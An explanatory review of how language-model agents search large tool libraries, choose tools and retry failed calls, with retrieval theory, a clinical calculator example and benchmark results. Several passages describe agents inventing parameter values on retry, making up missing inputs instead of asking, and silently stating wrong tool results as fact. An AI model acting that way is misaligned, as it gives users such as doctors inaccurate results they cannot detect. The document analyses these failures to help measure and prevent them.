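# Reliability of language models that select and run tools from large libraries

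## How an agent finds, chooses and runs a tool

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by deciding which other software to use, and when. A tool is a function, program or API (an interface through which one program requests data or work from another) that the agent can call and that returns a result. Tools can look up share prices, query databases or compute drug doses, for example. The tools available to an agent make up its tool library. Some libraries hold thousands of tools, and they grow quickly when developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools that run on different servers.

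The model sees only a tool's definition, which consists of a name, a plain-language description, and a parameter schema listing the tool's inputs and their types. A developer can put every definition into the prompt when there are only a few tools, but hundreds of definitions start to fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time. According to *Tool search tool*, a documentation page from the AI developer Anthropic, the tools from five common servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) can take up about 55,000 tokens, or word fragments, before the model has done any work. The number of tokens per tool varies widely. Anthropic elsewhere puts 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, while one of its engineering posts gives about 72,000 for a setup with 50 or more. Even at the lowest of these rates, a thousand tools would need about 200,000 tokens.

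Choosing also gets harder as the library grows. Anthropic warns that its Claude models pick the right tool less reliably once they have more than 30 to 50 available. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises starting a turn with fewer than 20, "though this is just a soft suggestion". Controlled experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect than these rules of thumb. Both companies conclude that an agent with a large library should search it and load only the few definitions it needs.

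### From request to answer

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for the creatinine clearance of a man aged 70 who weighs 72 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, and its clearance, in millilitres per minute, is a measure of how well they work. The request is a realistic one: researchers built the medical agent AgentMD to select and run clinical calculators of this kind. The right tool here is a calculator for the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which dates from 1976:

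clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For this man that is (140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.0), or 70 mL/min. (The 72 in the denominator is a constant, and it matches his weight only by coincidence. For women the formula multiplies the result by 0.85.)

The work of finding the calculator begins before the doctor asks anything. A program goes through the library and turns each definition into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Keetay (2025), in *Tool search with embeddings*, gives a worked example in code. The program joins a tool's name, description and parameters into a few lines of text, and a small embedding model converts those lines into 384 numbers. When a request comes in, the same model converts it into 384 numbers too. The program then compares the request vector q with each tool vector t by cosine similarity:

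cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program sorts the tools by this score and keeps the top K as the shortlist, a method called embedding search. For the query "I need to check the weather", Keetay's program ranked a current-weather tool first at 0.560, a forecast tool second at 0.508 and an air-quality tool third at 0.401. The example shows little beyond the mechanism, because its library has only eight tools and the program gave the model all eight definitions in both sample conversations, so the model called the right tool without searching.

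Some systems embed the user's own words as the search query. Others, including Keetay's, give the model a search tool and let it describe what it needs, so the doctor's request might become "creatinine clearance calculator". The search built into Anthropic's API matches text patterns or ranks tools by keyword, and developers who want embedding search must supply their own. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that in OpenAI's version the model can see an individual tool's name and description before it searches, and that loading the tool mostly adds the parameter schema.

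Shortlisting too many tools takes up context and makes the choice harder, as *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) points out, but shortlisting too few can leave out one that the agent needs later in the task. Anthropic returns up to five tools by default.

The model now reads the shortlist, chooses a tool and fills in its arguments. It can do this with a structured call, a JSON object (a standard text format for data) that gives the tool's name and arguments:

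`{"name": "creatinine_clearance", "arguments": {"age": 70, "weight": 72, "creatinine": 1.0}}`

Or it can write a code call, in which the tool appears inside a program:

`result = creatinine_clearance(age=70, weight=72, creatinine=1.0)`

Calling tools through code suits tasks with several steps, because one program can call multiple tools and pass results between them. Anthropic's *Manage tool context* describes a version in which Claude writes a single script that runs in an isolated environment called a sandbox.

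The model doesn't do the calculation in either case. In the flow OpenAI describes, the developer's application receives the call, runs the function, and sends the output back in a second request. Often a layer of code called a wrapper presents an underlying API to the agent as a tool, and it may also convert values or shorten the output. The model reads the result as text, then makes another call or answers the doctor.

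If a call fails, the application can return the error message so that the model can revise the call and run it again, in what is called a retry loop. Anthropic's API and MCP both have a field that marks a result as an error, and agent frameworks build on this. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gives the example of a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model to reflect on. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude corrects an invalid call and retries it two or three times before apologising to the user.

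### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an explicit error, such as an error code or an exception (the error a program raises when it cannot continue). A silent failure produces a wrong or incomplete result that looks normal. If the code runs but returns a wrong number, the failure is a silent miscalculation.

Retry loops respond to reported errors. When a tool fails without reporting one, the model has no error message to work from and no obvious reason to check the result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke tools on purpose and observed how agents reacted. They use "silent ingestion" to describe an agent accepting faulty data when it first receives it and basing its answer on that data, without retrying or flagging the problem.

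Kaynar and colleagues also apply the distinction to the agent's own answer. An agent fails silently when it states a wrong figure as fact, even if the tool it called failed loudly. Reporting that the data is unavailable is an honest failure, which the reader can act on.

Whether a failure is noticed can depend on what the surrounding software checks. When a tool search fails on Anthropic's servers, the API still returns status 200, the HTTP code for success, and puts the error in the body of the response. Software that checked only the status would miss the error. A search that runs properly but matches nothing returns an empty list and no error.

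### Was the right tool shown, was it chosen, and did it run correctly?

An evaluator cannot tell from a wrong final answer which step failed, so they have to check whether search returned the right tool, whether the model chose it, and whether the tool ran correctly.

Recall@K and completeness@K measure the quality of the shortlist that search gives the model. Recall@K is the share of the needed tools that appear in the top K results. Completeness@K is the share of requests for which every needed tool appears there. If the doctor also wanted a dose, the request might need two tools. A shortlist that included only one of them, the clearance calculator, would have a recall of 50% but fail on completeness. Any tool on the shortlist that is wrong for the request is a distractor.

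It makes sense to score the model's choice separately, using only requests where the right tool was available to choose. Otherwise, search failures count as the model's errors. Whether a tool runs correctly depends on the arguments, any code around the call, the tool's own behaviour and the model's reading of the output. Losses build up across the steps. If search, choice and execution each succeed on 90% of the requests that reach them, only 73% of requests get through all three.

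Many classifications of agent errors leave out the search for a tool. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes one scheme with four categories: wrong tools, bad inputs, execution errors and misread outputs. The scheme is useful for classifying errors in choosing and running a tool, but it has no category for cases where the model never saw the tool it needed.

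### One request, four failures

The doctor's request can go wrong at each of these points.

**The calculator is missing from the shortlist.** Suppose the library has many kidney tools, K is five, and the Cockcroft-Gault calculator ranks sixth. The model then sees five wrong tools and no sign that the right one is missing. A plain similarity ranking returns K tools however poor the matches are. When Keetay searched eight tools for "stock market data" and asked for three, the third was a compound-interest calculator with a score of 0.244. The model might search again, report that it has no suitable tool, pick one of the five, or write the formula from memory. If it writes the formula correctly, it will answer 70, and an evaluator who checks only final answers won't learn that the search failed.

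**The model chooses a similar formula.** The calculator is on the shortlist this time, but so is one for the 2021 CKD-EPI equation, which also describes kidney function and takes creatinine and age. This equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, and scales it to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. According to NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, it uses sex but not weight. For this man it gives about 81 mL/min per 1.73 m². The calculation is correct but gives a different quantity from the one needed. In *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient*, a review of blood-thinning drugs for people with heart and kidney disease, Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues (2026) stress that the two quantities are not interchangeable when a doctor sets a dose.

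The choice is wrong here because the doctor asked for creatinine clearance by name. If the request had been vaguer, such as "how well do his kidneys work?", the choice would be harder to call an error, because experts disagree about which quantity doctors should use. The National Kidney Foundation, in *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance*, advocates moving away from Cockcroft-Gault for decisions about medication, in favour of filtration rates adjusted to the patient's own body size. Sorce and colleagues would keep Cockcroft-Gault for dosing these drugs until there is evidence from patient outcomes. A test that scores tool choice therefore needs requests precise enough to have one right tool.

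**The model invents a value when it retries.** This time the model chooses the right tool but leaves out the weight. The interpreter raises an exception, the application returns the message, and the model tries again. It should take the weight of 72 kg from the request, but it enters 80 kg, a plausible weight for a man, and the tool returns 78 mL/min. The retry clears the exception, so nothing signals that the result is wrong.

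A model is more likely to make up a parameter value when the user never supplied one. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. A model may respond by calling the weather tool for New York. Anthropic says its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice that the location is missing and ask for it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ambiguous instructions in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters rather than ask.

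A hospital record might list the same man at 158.7 pounds. If the model copies that number into the call unconverted, the tool computes 70 × 158.7 / 72 and returns about 154 mL/min, more than twice the correct figure. The tool raises no exception, so the retry loop never starts. Strict modes, which force a call to match the tool's schema, would not catch the error either. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a guarantee that a number field contains a number, which 158.7 satisfies.

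A check on the result might catch this case. The formula came from data on 249 men whose clearance ran from roughly 30 to 130 mL/min, according to Tufts Medicine's *Estimating equations*, so a wrapper could reject a result of 154 as out of range. But if the man's creatinine were 2.0 instead of 1.0, his clearance would be 35 mL/min, and the same mistake with pounds would give 77. Both numbers are within the range, so the check would miss the error. For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, European labelling calls for a lower dose of the blood thinner rivaroxaban when clearance is between 15 and 49 mL/min, according to Sorce and colleagues. If the man had this condition, the mistake would lead to him getting the full dose instead of the lower one.

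## What theory predicts about search, choice and retries

How often failures like these reach a user depends on how errors at each step combine. Simple mathematics gives predictions, but its assumptions may not hold for tool libraries.

### Multiplying the success rates

For one request that needs one tool, the chance of getting through every step is

P(success) = P(shown) × P(chosen | shown) × P(runs correctly | chosen)

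where the vertical bar means "given that". The equation is exact in this form, even if the steps depend on each other, because each rate counts only the requests that got through the steps before it. The chance of a correct answer can be higher, since a model sometimes gets there without the tool.

The product of the search and tool-choice success rates is only an estimate when the rates come from separate tests, such as a search benchmark and a tool-choice benchmark that always includes the right tool. Requests that are hard for search may also be hard for the model. If so, the model will do better than its benchmark score on requests where search finds the right tool, and the product will be too low. Improving the search will then help less than expected from the old rates, because the additional requests where it finds the right tool will be the hard ones.

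The more tools a task needs, the less likely search is to find them all. If search finds each tool independently with probability r, it finds all k tools a task needs with probability r^k. A search with 90% recall would therefore have a completeness (the share of tasks for which it finds every tool) of about 59% on five-tool tasks and 35% on ten-tool tasks. The same formula applies to long runs of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, whose chance of a perfect run falls below one half at 69 steps.

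Independence is a strong assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows why with an agent whose two steps both depend on the toss of one fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so the product is 1/4. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true rate is 1/2, and if one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is 0. For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

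P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

so a positive correlation raises the result above the product and a negative one lowers it. On the five-tool task, 90% recall is compatible with any completeness from 50% to 90%. The figure is 90% if search always finds either all five tools or none, and 50% if every failed request is missing exactly one. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which concerns agents that work out value-added tax, describes the same pattern: accuracy beats the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases and falls short of it when they are dispersed.

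Completeness in tool search could be above or below r^k, so an evaluator has to measure it. The search might miss every tool needed for a request in unusual vocabulary, which would cluster the errors and push completeness above r^k. But the needed tools also compete for places on one shortlist, and a query vector close to the clearance calculator may be far from a tool that looks up drug interactions. That would spread the misses over more requests and push completeness below r^k.

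Positively correlated errors make the number of failed steps more variable, which can mean more runs with no failures at all if the average stays the same. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives this greater variability, but appears to be mistaken in arguing that such errors make success on long tasks fall faster than the product of the steps' success rates. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, the chance that both succeed is 90%, but the paper's formula puts it at no more than 75%.

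### Which sets of tools can a search return?

Embedding search represents a whole request as one vector, even if the request needs several unrelated tools. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of dimensions (how many numbers each vector contains) limits which sets of items a search can return.

Suppose a library has n items and a search should be able to return any set of k of them. For every such set there must be some query vector that scores all the members above all the non-members. Weller and colleagues also require a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest-scoring member and the highest-scoring non-member, to leave room for noise. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

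d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items. The proof works by packing balls into a space. Each set needs its own query vector, and the gap forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ centred on the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them, so a search can return at most that many sets.

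This limit is very loose for tool libraries. Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1 as roughly standard for real models. At that value, embeddings must have at least 13 dimensions to return every possible set of five tools from a library of 1,000, and at least 18 for a library of 10,000. The small embedding model in Keetay's example has 384 dimensions.

The formula gives only a minimum, so it can't show that 384 dimensions are enough. Weller and colleagues tested this by letting an optimiser place the vectors freely, with no language involved, and adding items until it could no longer make every pair retrievable. A hundred items needed more than 18 dimensions, while the theoretical minimum was 4. The curve they fitted to their results puts the limit for 512 dimensions at about 500,000 items, but that is a long extrapolation from small experiments.

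Later proofs suggest that dimensions are even less of an obstacle. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for sets of k if the gap can be arbitrarily small, so 11 are enough for sets of five, whatever the size of the library. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also find that the minimum number of dimensions grows with k, not with the number of items.

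A tiny gap isn't much use in practice, because small changes in the wording of a definition could reverse the ranking. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, therefore asked how many dimensions the widest possible gap requires. For sets of k tools from a library of n, the number is proportional to k log(n/k). That expression is about 26 for five tools out of 1,000, but it has to be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The widest possible gap also shrinks as sets grow, to about 1/√k by Wang and colleagues' formula. A gap of 0.2, the one in Weller and colleagues' figures, is therefore impossible in any number of dimensions if requests need more than about 25 tools.

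Tool search is also easier than the task in these theorems, because it only has to return the combinations of tools that users ask for, and the shortlist can include a few extras.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, on which embedding models do very badly. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a fictional person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two right answers, both from the same group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair in that group.

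The best model that uses one vector per text placed only 19% of the right documents in its top 100, according to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. BM25, a much older method that ranks documents by keywords, reached nearly 90%, and ModernColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, reached 65%.

A lack of dimensions can't explain these scores. On a smaller version of the test with just the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding model still found less than 60% of the right answers in its top two. The optimiser had solved that version with 12 dimensions, while the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses in the models.

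The most likely weakness is the query encoder, the model that turns a request into a vector. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this on 20 document datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched directly for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal vectors would have found at least 95% of the right documents. Vectors from real encoders rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%.

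It is less clear how far training can fix this. Weller and colleagues trained a model on examples similar to LIMIT, and the share of right answers in its top ten rose from almost nothing to only 2.8%. Archish S and colleagues raised it from about 1% to about 40% with a different model and training method, but their model's recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard web-search test, fell from 63% to 38%. Wikum and colleagues trained a larger model until it answered the LIMIT training queries perfectly, but it then found only 7% of the right documents for new queries.

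None of these experiments used tools. A LIMIT document lists dozens of unrelated things a person likes, whereas a tool definition usually describes one function, so LIMIT is probably harder than most tool searches. A tool that bundles many functions under one description would be closer to a LIMIT document.

Keyword search can also fail when a query and a document use different words, so BM25's success on LIMIT isn't a reason to rely on it. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents of LIMIT's small version with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, against 39% for one of the embedding models. Similarly, if a doctor asks about "kidney function", a keyword search could miss a tool whose definition mentions only "creatinine clearance".

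A growing library can also hurt search for a reason unrelated to dimensions. Each added tool might outscore the right one, a problem Archish S and colleagues call drowning. Suppose each wrong tool has a 0.1% chance of outscoring the right one, independently of the others. A shortlist of five would then include the right tool 99.6% of the time with 1,000 tools, 44% with 5,000 and 3% with 10,000.

Search accuracy in a real library would decline more gradually, because some requests are easier than others and many new tools would be unrelated to the request. Archish S and colleagues saw a milder decline when they added passages from MS MARCO to a collection of scientific abstracts, with the share of right documents in the top ten falling by roughly 20%. For a library with thousands of tools, drowning seems a more realistic worry than the dimension bound.

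### Correcting the shortlist for luck

The obvious remedy for a tool that ranks too low is a longer shortlist. But a longer shortlist also includes more of the right tools by luck, which can make a poor search look good. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, proposed a measure called Bits-over-Random to correct for this:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist includes at least one relevant tool, and P_rand is the share that a random shortlist of the same length would achieve. Each extra bit means that the search does twice as well relative to chance. If R of the N tools in the library are relevant and the shortlist has K places, then

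P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

The fraction is the chance that a random draw of K tools misses all the relevant ones. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric baseline.

Correcting for chance is useful when judging a search. On a collection of newsgroup posts, Repantis and colleagues found that two search methods both succeeded more than 99% of the time with 100 results. But the average query had 572 relevant posts out of 11,314, so 100 posts picked at random would have done just as well.

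When K and R are small compared with N, P_rand is approximately 1 − e^(−KR/N). It reaches 95% when KR/N is 3 and 99% when KR/N is 4.6. At these values, even a perfect search can barely beat chance, and its score can't exceed 0.07 bits. Repantis and colleagues call the range of KR/N from 3 to 5 the "collapse zone" and argue that agents enter it easily because tool libraries are small.

Their main example is an agent with 58 tools, and they assume four of them are relevant to a typical task. The table gives the exact figures for shortlists of different lengths. The last two columns show the highest score a perfect search could get, first when success means including at least one relevant tool and then when it means including all four.

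| Tools shown (K) | KR/N | Random success, at least one | Highest BoR, at least one | Highest BoR, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 31.0% | 1.69 bits | 16.4 bits |
| 20 | 1.38 | 82.6% | 0.28 bits | 6.5 bits |
| 30 | 2.07 | 95.2% | 0.07 bits | 4.0 bits |
| 44 | 3.03 | 99.8% | 0.003 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 58 | 4.00 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The 3-to-5 rule is too lenient for a library this small, since a random shortlist succeeds 95% of the time at 30 tools, where KR/N is only about 2. But whether search loses its advantage over chance depends heavily on what counts as success. If the task needs all four tools, a random shortlist of 20 includes them only 1.1% of the time, so a good search is still far better than chance.

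### Does low selectivity make the model choose worse?

Repantis and colleagues also link the collapse to agents picking the wrong tool, especially among tools with similar names. The formula doesn't support this link, because it compares two ways of filling a shortlist and doesn't account for the model that reads the shortlist or how similar the tools are.

Two agents could show their models the same 20 tools for a request with one right answer, even if one agent has only those 20 tools and the other found them by searching a library of 2,000. The highest possible score would be 0 bits for the first agent and 6.6 bits for the second, although both models receive identical prompts and nothing in those prompts would lead them to choose differently.

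The number of relevant tools, R, causes a similar problem. The choice is easier if any of four tools would do the job than if only one would, but a larger R raises the chance baseline and lowers the score.

Repantis and colleagues offer an experiment as evidence that the collapse does harm. They had a language model classify newsgroup posts with the help of search results. When the number of results rose from 10 to 100, accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with the other. These drops are large, but each setting had only 50 queries. The longer list also put ten times as much text in the prompt, most of it irrelevant, and this distraction could explain the whole drop. To separate the effect of distraction from that of the collapse, an experimenter would have to keep the list fixed and change only the size of the library behind it.

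A follow-up by some of the same researchers shows that a list with a lower score can give a better result. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose from a library of 370 tools. When the list held only the top-ranked tool, that tool was the right one for 65.0% of requests, and the model always picked it because it had no alternative. With five tools, the list included the right one for 84.2% of requests and the model picked it in 87.1% of those cases, so the agent got 73.3% right overall. By the formula, the one-tool list scores 7.9 bits and the five-tool list 6.0.

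The advice to keep shortlists short may still be sound, since the model chose less accurately with five tools than with one. But the case for it depends on how much distractors confuse the model, which only experiments can measure.

### What happens when only loud failures trigger a retry

A retry loop works on the last step, after the model has chosen a tool. Its effect follows from elementary probability. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability c, fails loudly with probability l and fails silently with probability s, where the three add up to 1. The loop stops as soon as an attempt produces a normal-looking result, right or wrong. If attempts are independent and the loop can continue indefinitely, the chance that it ends with a silent error is

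s + ls + l²s + … = s / (1 − l) = s / (c + s)

and the chance that it ends correctly is c / (c + s). With c = 0.6, l = 0.3 and s = 0.1, correct answers rise from 60% of requests to 85.7%, and silent errors rise from 10% to 14.3%.

In this model, retrying doesn't make a normal-looking result less trustworthy. Without retries, 70% of requests produce such a result, and one in seven of those is wrong. The other 30% return error messages. With unlimited retries, every request produces a normal-looking result, and one in seven is still wrong.

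Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a silent error does. Each loud failure that enters the retry loop has a six in seven chance of ending in a correct answer and a one in seven chance of ending in a silent error. If a loud failure counts as zero, retrying is worthwhile as long as a silent error does less than six times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong drug dose could easily do more harm than that.

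Real loops stop after a few tries, but this limit has little effect on the result, since two retries already bring silent errors to 13.9%. The result depends more on the assumption that attempts are independent and equally reliable, as these variations on the same first attempt show.

| Situation | Correct | Silently wrong | Still failing loudly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
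| Two independent retries | 83.4% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Unlimited independent retries | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Unlimited retries, half the requests easy and half hard | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Unlimited retries, repaired code more error-prone | 77.1% | 22.9% | 0% |
| Unlimited retries, error message helps the repair | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

In the row with easy and hard requests, the model is no worse on a retry than on its first attempt. Easy requests have c = 0.9, l = 0.05 and s = 0.05, and hard ones have c = 0.3, l = 0.55 and s = 0.15, so the averages match the original example. But hard requests fail loudly far more often, so they make up most of the retries, and when they do produce a result, it is wrong a third of the time.

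Repaired code may also be worse than a first attempt, for example because the model invents a value to satisfy the interpreter. If the rates for later attempts are c′, l′ and s′, the total chance of a silent error becomes

s + l × s′ / (c′ + s′)

The table uses c′ = 0.4, l′ = 0.3 and s′ = 0.3, which more than doubles silent errors compared with not retrying. The outcome depends on the balance between s′ and c′. If repairs fail loudly more often but correct results still outnumber silent errors by six to one, unlimited retries take more attempts but produce the same final rates of correct results and silent errors.

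Some evidence suggests that later attempts go worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may account for part of the difference, and these rates don't measure how many of the failures were silent.

A clear error message, such as one that identifies the missing argument, may make the second attempt better than the first. The last row of the table assumes this, with c′ = 0.85, l′ = 0.1 and s′ = 0.05. Even then, the rate of silent errors can't fall below the 10% from first attempts, because silent errors never trigger a retry.

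Reducing the 10% silent error rate requires a check that turns silent errors into loud ones, such as a wrapper that rejects impossible values. If a check caught half of the silent errors on every attempt without rejecting any correct results, s would fall to 0.05 and l would rise to 0.35. Unlimited independent retries would then end in a silent error 7.7% of the time instead of 14.3%, and in a correct answer 92.3% of the time. The check would have to catch wrong choices of tool as well as faulty calls, because a calculator for the wrong formula runs without raising an error.

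## Retrieval tests: does the right tool reach the shortlist?

Researchers measure how often search finds the right tools by running it on a test collection, which consists of a library of tool definitions, a set of requests, and labels that record which tools each request needs. People who build these collections often start with the tools. They sample a few, have a language model write a request that those tools would satisfy, and label the same tools as the right answer (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*). A program then searches the library with each request and compares the top K results with the labels, without involving an agent or running any tools.

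Completeness@K is stricter than recall@K because it gives no credit for finding only some of the needed tools. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* that completeness@K matters more, since one missing tool can stop a whole task. For example, an agent can't edit an issue in Linear, a project-tracking app, without a tool for finding the issue. The two measures are the same for requests that need only one tool.

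Some studies report the hit rate, a more lenient measure than either, which counts a success if at least one relevant tool appears in the shortlist. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran 140 requests against 121 tools and recommend a shortlist of three, which had a hit rate of 97.1% but a recall of only 59.6%. These figures are rough, because the paper also reports a hit rate of 85.0% and a precision of 92.1% for a shortlist of one, and by its own definitions those two should be equal.

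### ToolRet and later scores

In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced ToolRet, a collection of requests and tools, and found that ordinary search methods do badly on it. They built it by merging more than 30 existing datasets on tool use, grouping similar requests and sampling one from each group. The released version has 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools, slightly more than the paper describes. Most of the tools are web APIs, and the rest are code functions and apps with free-text descriptions.

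NV-Embed-v1, the best embedding model tested, put every needed tool in the top ten for only 32.1% of requests, even though it does well on standard document-search tests. BM25 keyword ranking reached 22.2%, still better than several neural models.

Shi and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, requests share few words with the definitions of the tools they need. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averages 0.06 in ToolRet, compared with 0.27 in MTEB, a standard set of search tests. Second, the models had learned to find documents rather than tools. Training them on more than 200,000 tool requests improved their scores, which supports the second explanation.

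ToolRet scores depend heavily on whether the search includes the optional instruction that comes with each request. The instruction describes the kind of tool to look for, such as "retrieve tools that process audio inputs to produce accurate textual transcriptions". GPT-4o wrote most of these instructions after being given the correct tools. An agent could write a similar instruction for itself, but it wouldn't know the correct tools beforehand, so scores with instructions probably overstate how well its searches would work.

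| Search method | Tested by | Hints from the right tools | Completeness@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shi and colleagues | No | 22.2% |
| NV-Embed-v1 | Shi and colleagues | No | 32.1% |
| NV-Embed-v1 with the best reranker | Shi and colleagues | No | 34.1% |
| NV-Embed-v1 with the same reranker | Shi and colleagues | Yes | 48.9% |
| BM25 | Partee and colleagues | No | 28.8% |
| Arcade's Tool Recommendation | Partee and colleagues | No | 45.2% |

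Partee and colleagues, who published their scores in October 2026, work for Arcade, the company that sells the system they tested. Their 45.2% isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, because they weight every request equally while Shi and colleagues average three categories of tool. On that three-category average, Arcade's system scores 42.4% and BM25 scores 25.4%. The test set-up also affects scores. On another ranking measure, one embedding model scored about five points higher in Arcade's tests than in the original ones. The fairest comparison is therefore with BM25 in the same set-up, which Arcade's system beat by 57%. Arcade's system did worst on the free-text apps, with a completeness of 27.2%, while an older open model, GritLM-7B, scored 38.2% on them in the 2025 tests.

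The highest recent score, 59.2%, comes from the HONOR Agentic Search Team's *MagicSelector* (2026). That system used the hints and trained on 10,000 ToolRet examples, so its lead over Arcade doesn't show that it would do better on an unfamiliar library.

Other collections are much easier. *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026) reports that ordinary embedding models put the right tool in the top 20 for 97% to 98% of requests in StableToolBench, but for far fewer in ToolRet. A vendor's retrieval score is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor names the collection.

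### Requests that need several tools

ToolRet's overall average hides how badly search does on requests that need several tools, because 55% of its requests need only one. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) grouped the requests by the number of tools needed. Zhang also made the test easier by searching only the tools from each request's original dataset. With bge-base, a common embedding model, completeness in the top ten was 67.2% for requests that needed one tool, 42.6% for two, 16.9% for three and 12.9% for four or more.

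If search found each tool independently 67.2% of the time, completeness would be 45% for requests that need two tools, 30% for three and 20% for four. The measured figures are lower, at least partly because individual tools are harder to find when a request needs more than one. On those requests, the embedding-based methods had a recall of only 53% to 61%.

Zhang then tested whether an incomplete shortlist stops an agent from completing tasks, using 60 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent received 16 APIs chosen by COLT, a search method that learns which tools belong together. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the shortlist was complete, but on only 2 of the other 39. When Zhang gave it exactly the right APIs for those 39 tasks, it still failed on 13 because they were hard. It succeeded on the other 26, so missing tools caused most of the failures.

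### Why search misses tools

Some tool definitions say too little, and others bury the tool's purpose in detail. In an example from *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a podcast producer wants to remove background noise from audio files. The right tool does this, but its definition describes "speech enhancement" with a named model, a training dataset and a sampling frequency, and BM25 ranked it 24th. Tool names can also be unhelpful. Repantis and colleagues mention a tool called `reflect_notes` that is the right choice for questions about time dilation.

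**Near-duplicate tools.** Tools for reading, writing, copying and moving files have very similar definitions, and Mudunuri and colleagues blame this similarity for poor results on file requests. Recall in the top three was 49.3% for file tools and only slightly higher, 52.0%, for database tools, which they describe as easy to tell apart. Their figures are therefore weak evidence for the explanation.

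A vague request such as "Help me with my project" could call for code, file or database tools. Mudunuri and colleagues found that search returned a mixture of these and often missed the kind the user wanted. Better ranking can't fix this when the request lacks the information needed to choose, so the agent has to ask the user or use the earlier conversation.

Some requests need tools from two domains. For example, "Commit the database schema changes to GitHub" needs one tool that reads the database and another that writes to GitHub. Mudunuri and colleagues turned the whole request into one vector, and the top results sometimes included tools from only one domain.

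**Retrieval can miss steps that the request doesn't mention.** A user who asks an agent to edit an issue is unlikely to add that it must look up the issue's identifier first. In Arcade's own toolkits, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply. Zhang saw this problem with AnyTool, a method in which language-model agents browse the library by category. AnyTool returned an incomplete set of APIs for 241 of 345 AppWorld requests. In 162 of those cases, the main problem was that it found the API for the requested action but not the ones that produce its inputs.

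Partee and colleagues conclude that most misses come from how the agent splits the task. They ran the coding agent Codex 327 times on office workflows that involved apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The agent described one or more subtasks to the search tool, which returned five tools for each. The first search returned every needed tool in 304 sessions (93%). In the other 23, it missed the tools for 24 needed calls. Later searches returned the tools for 10 of these, once the agent described a subtask it had left out at first, but no search returned the tools for another 13. Partee and colleagues count only one of the 24 as a ranking error, which implies that the agent never properly asked for the 13 either.

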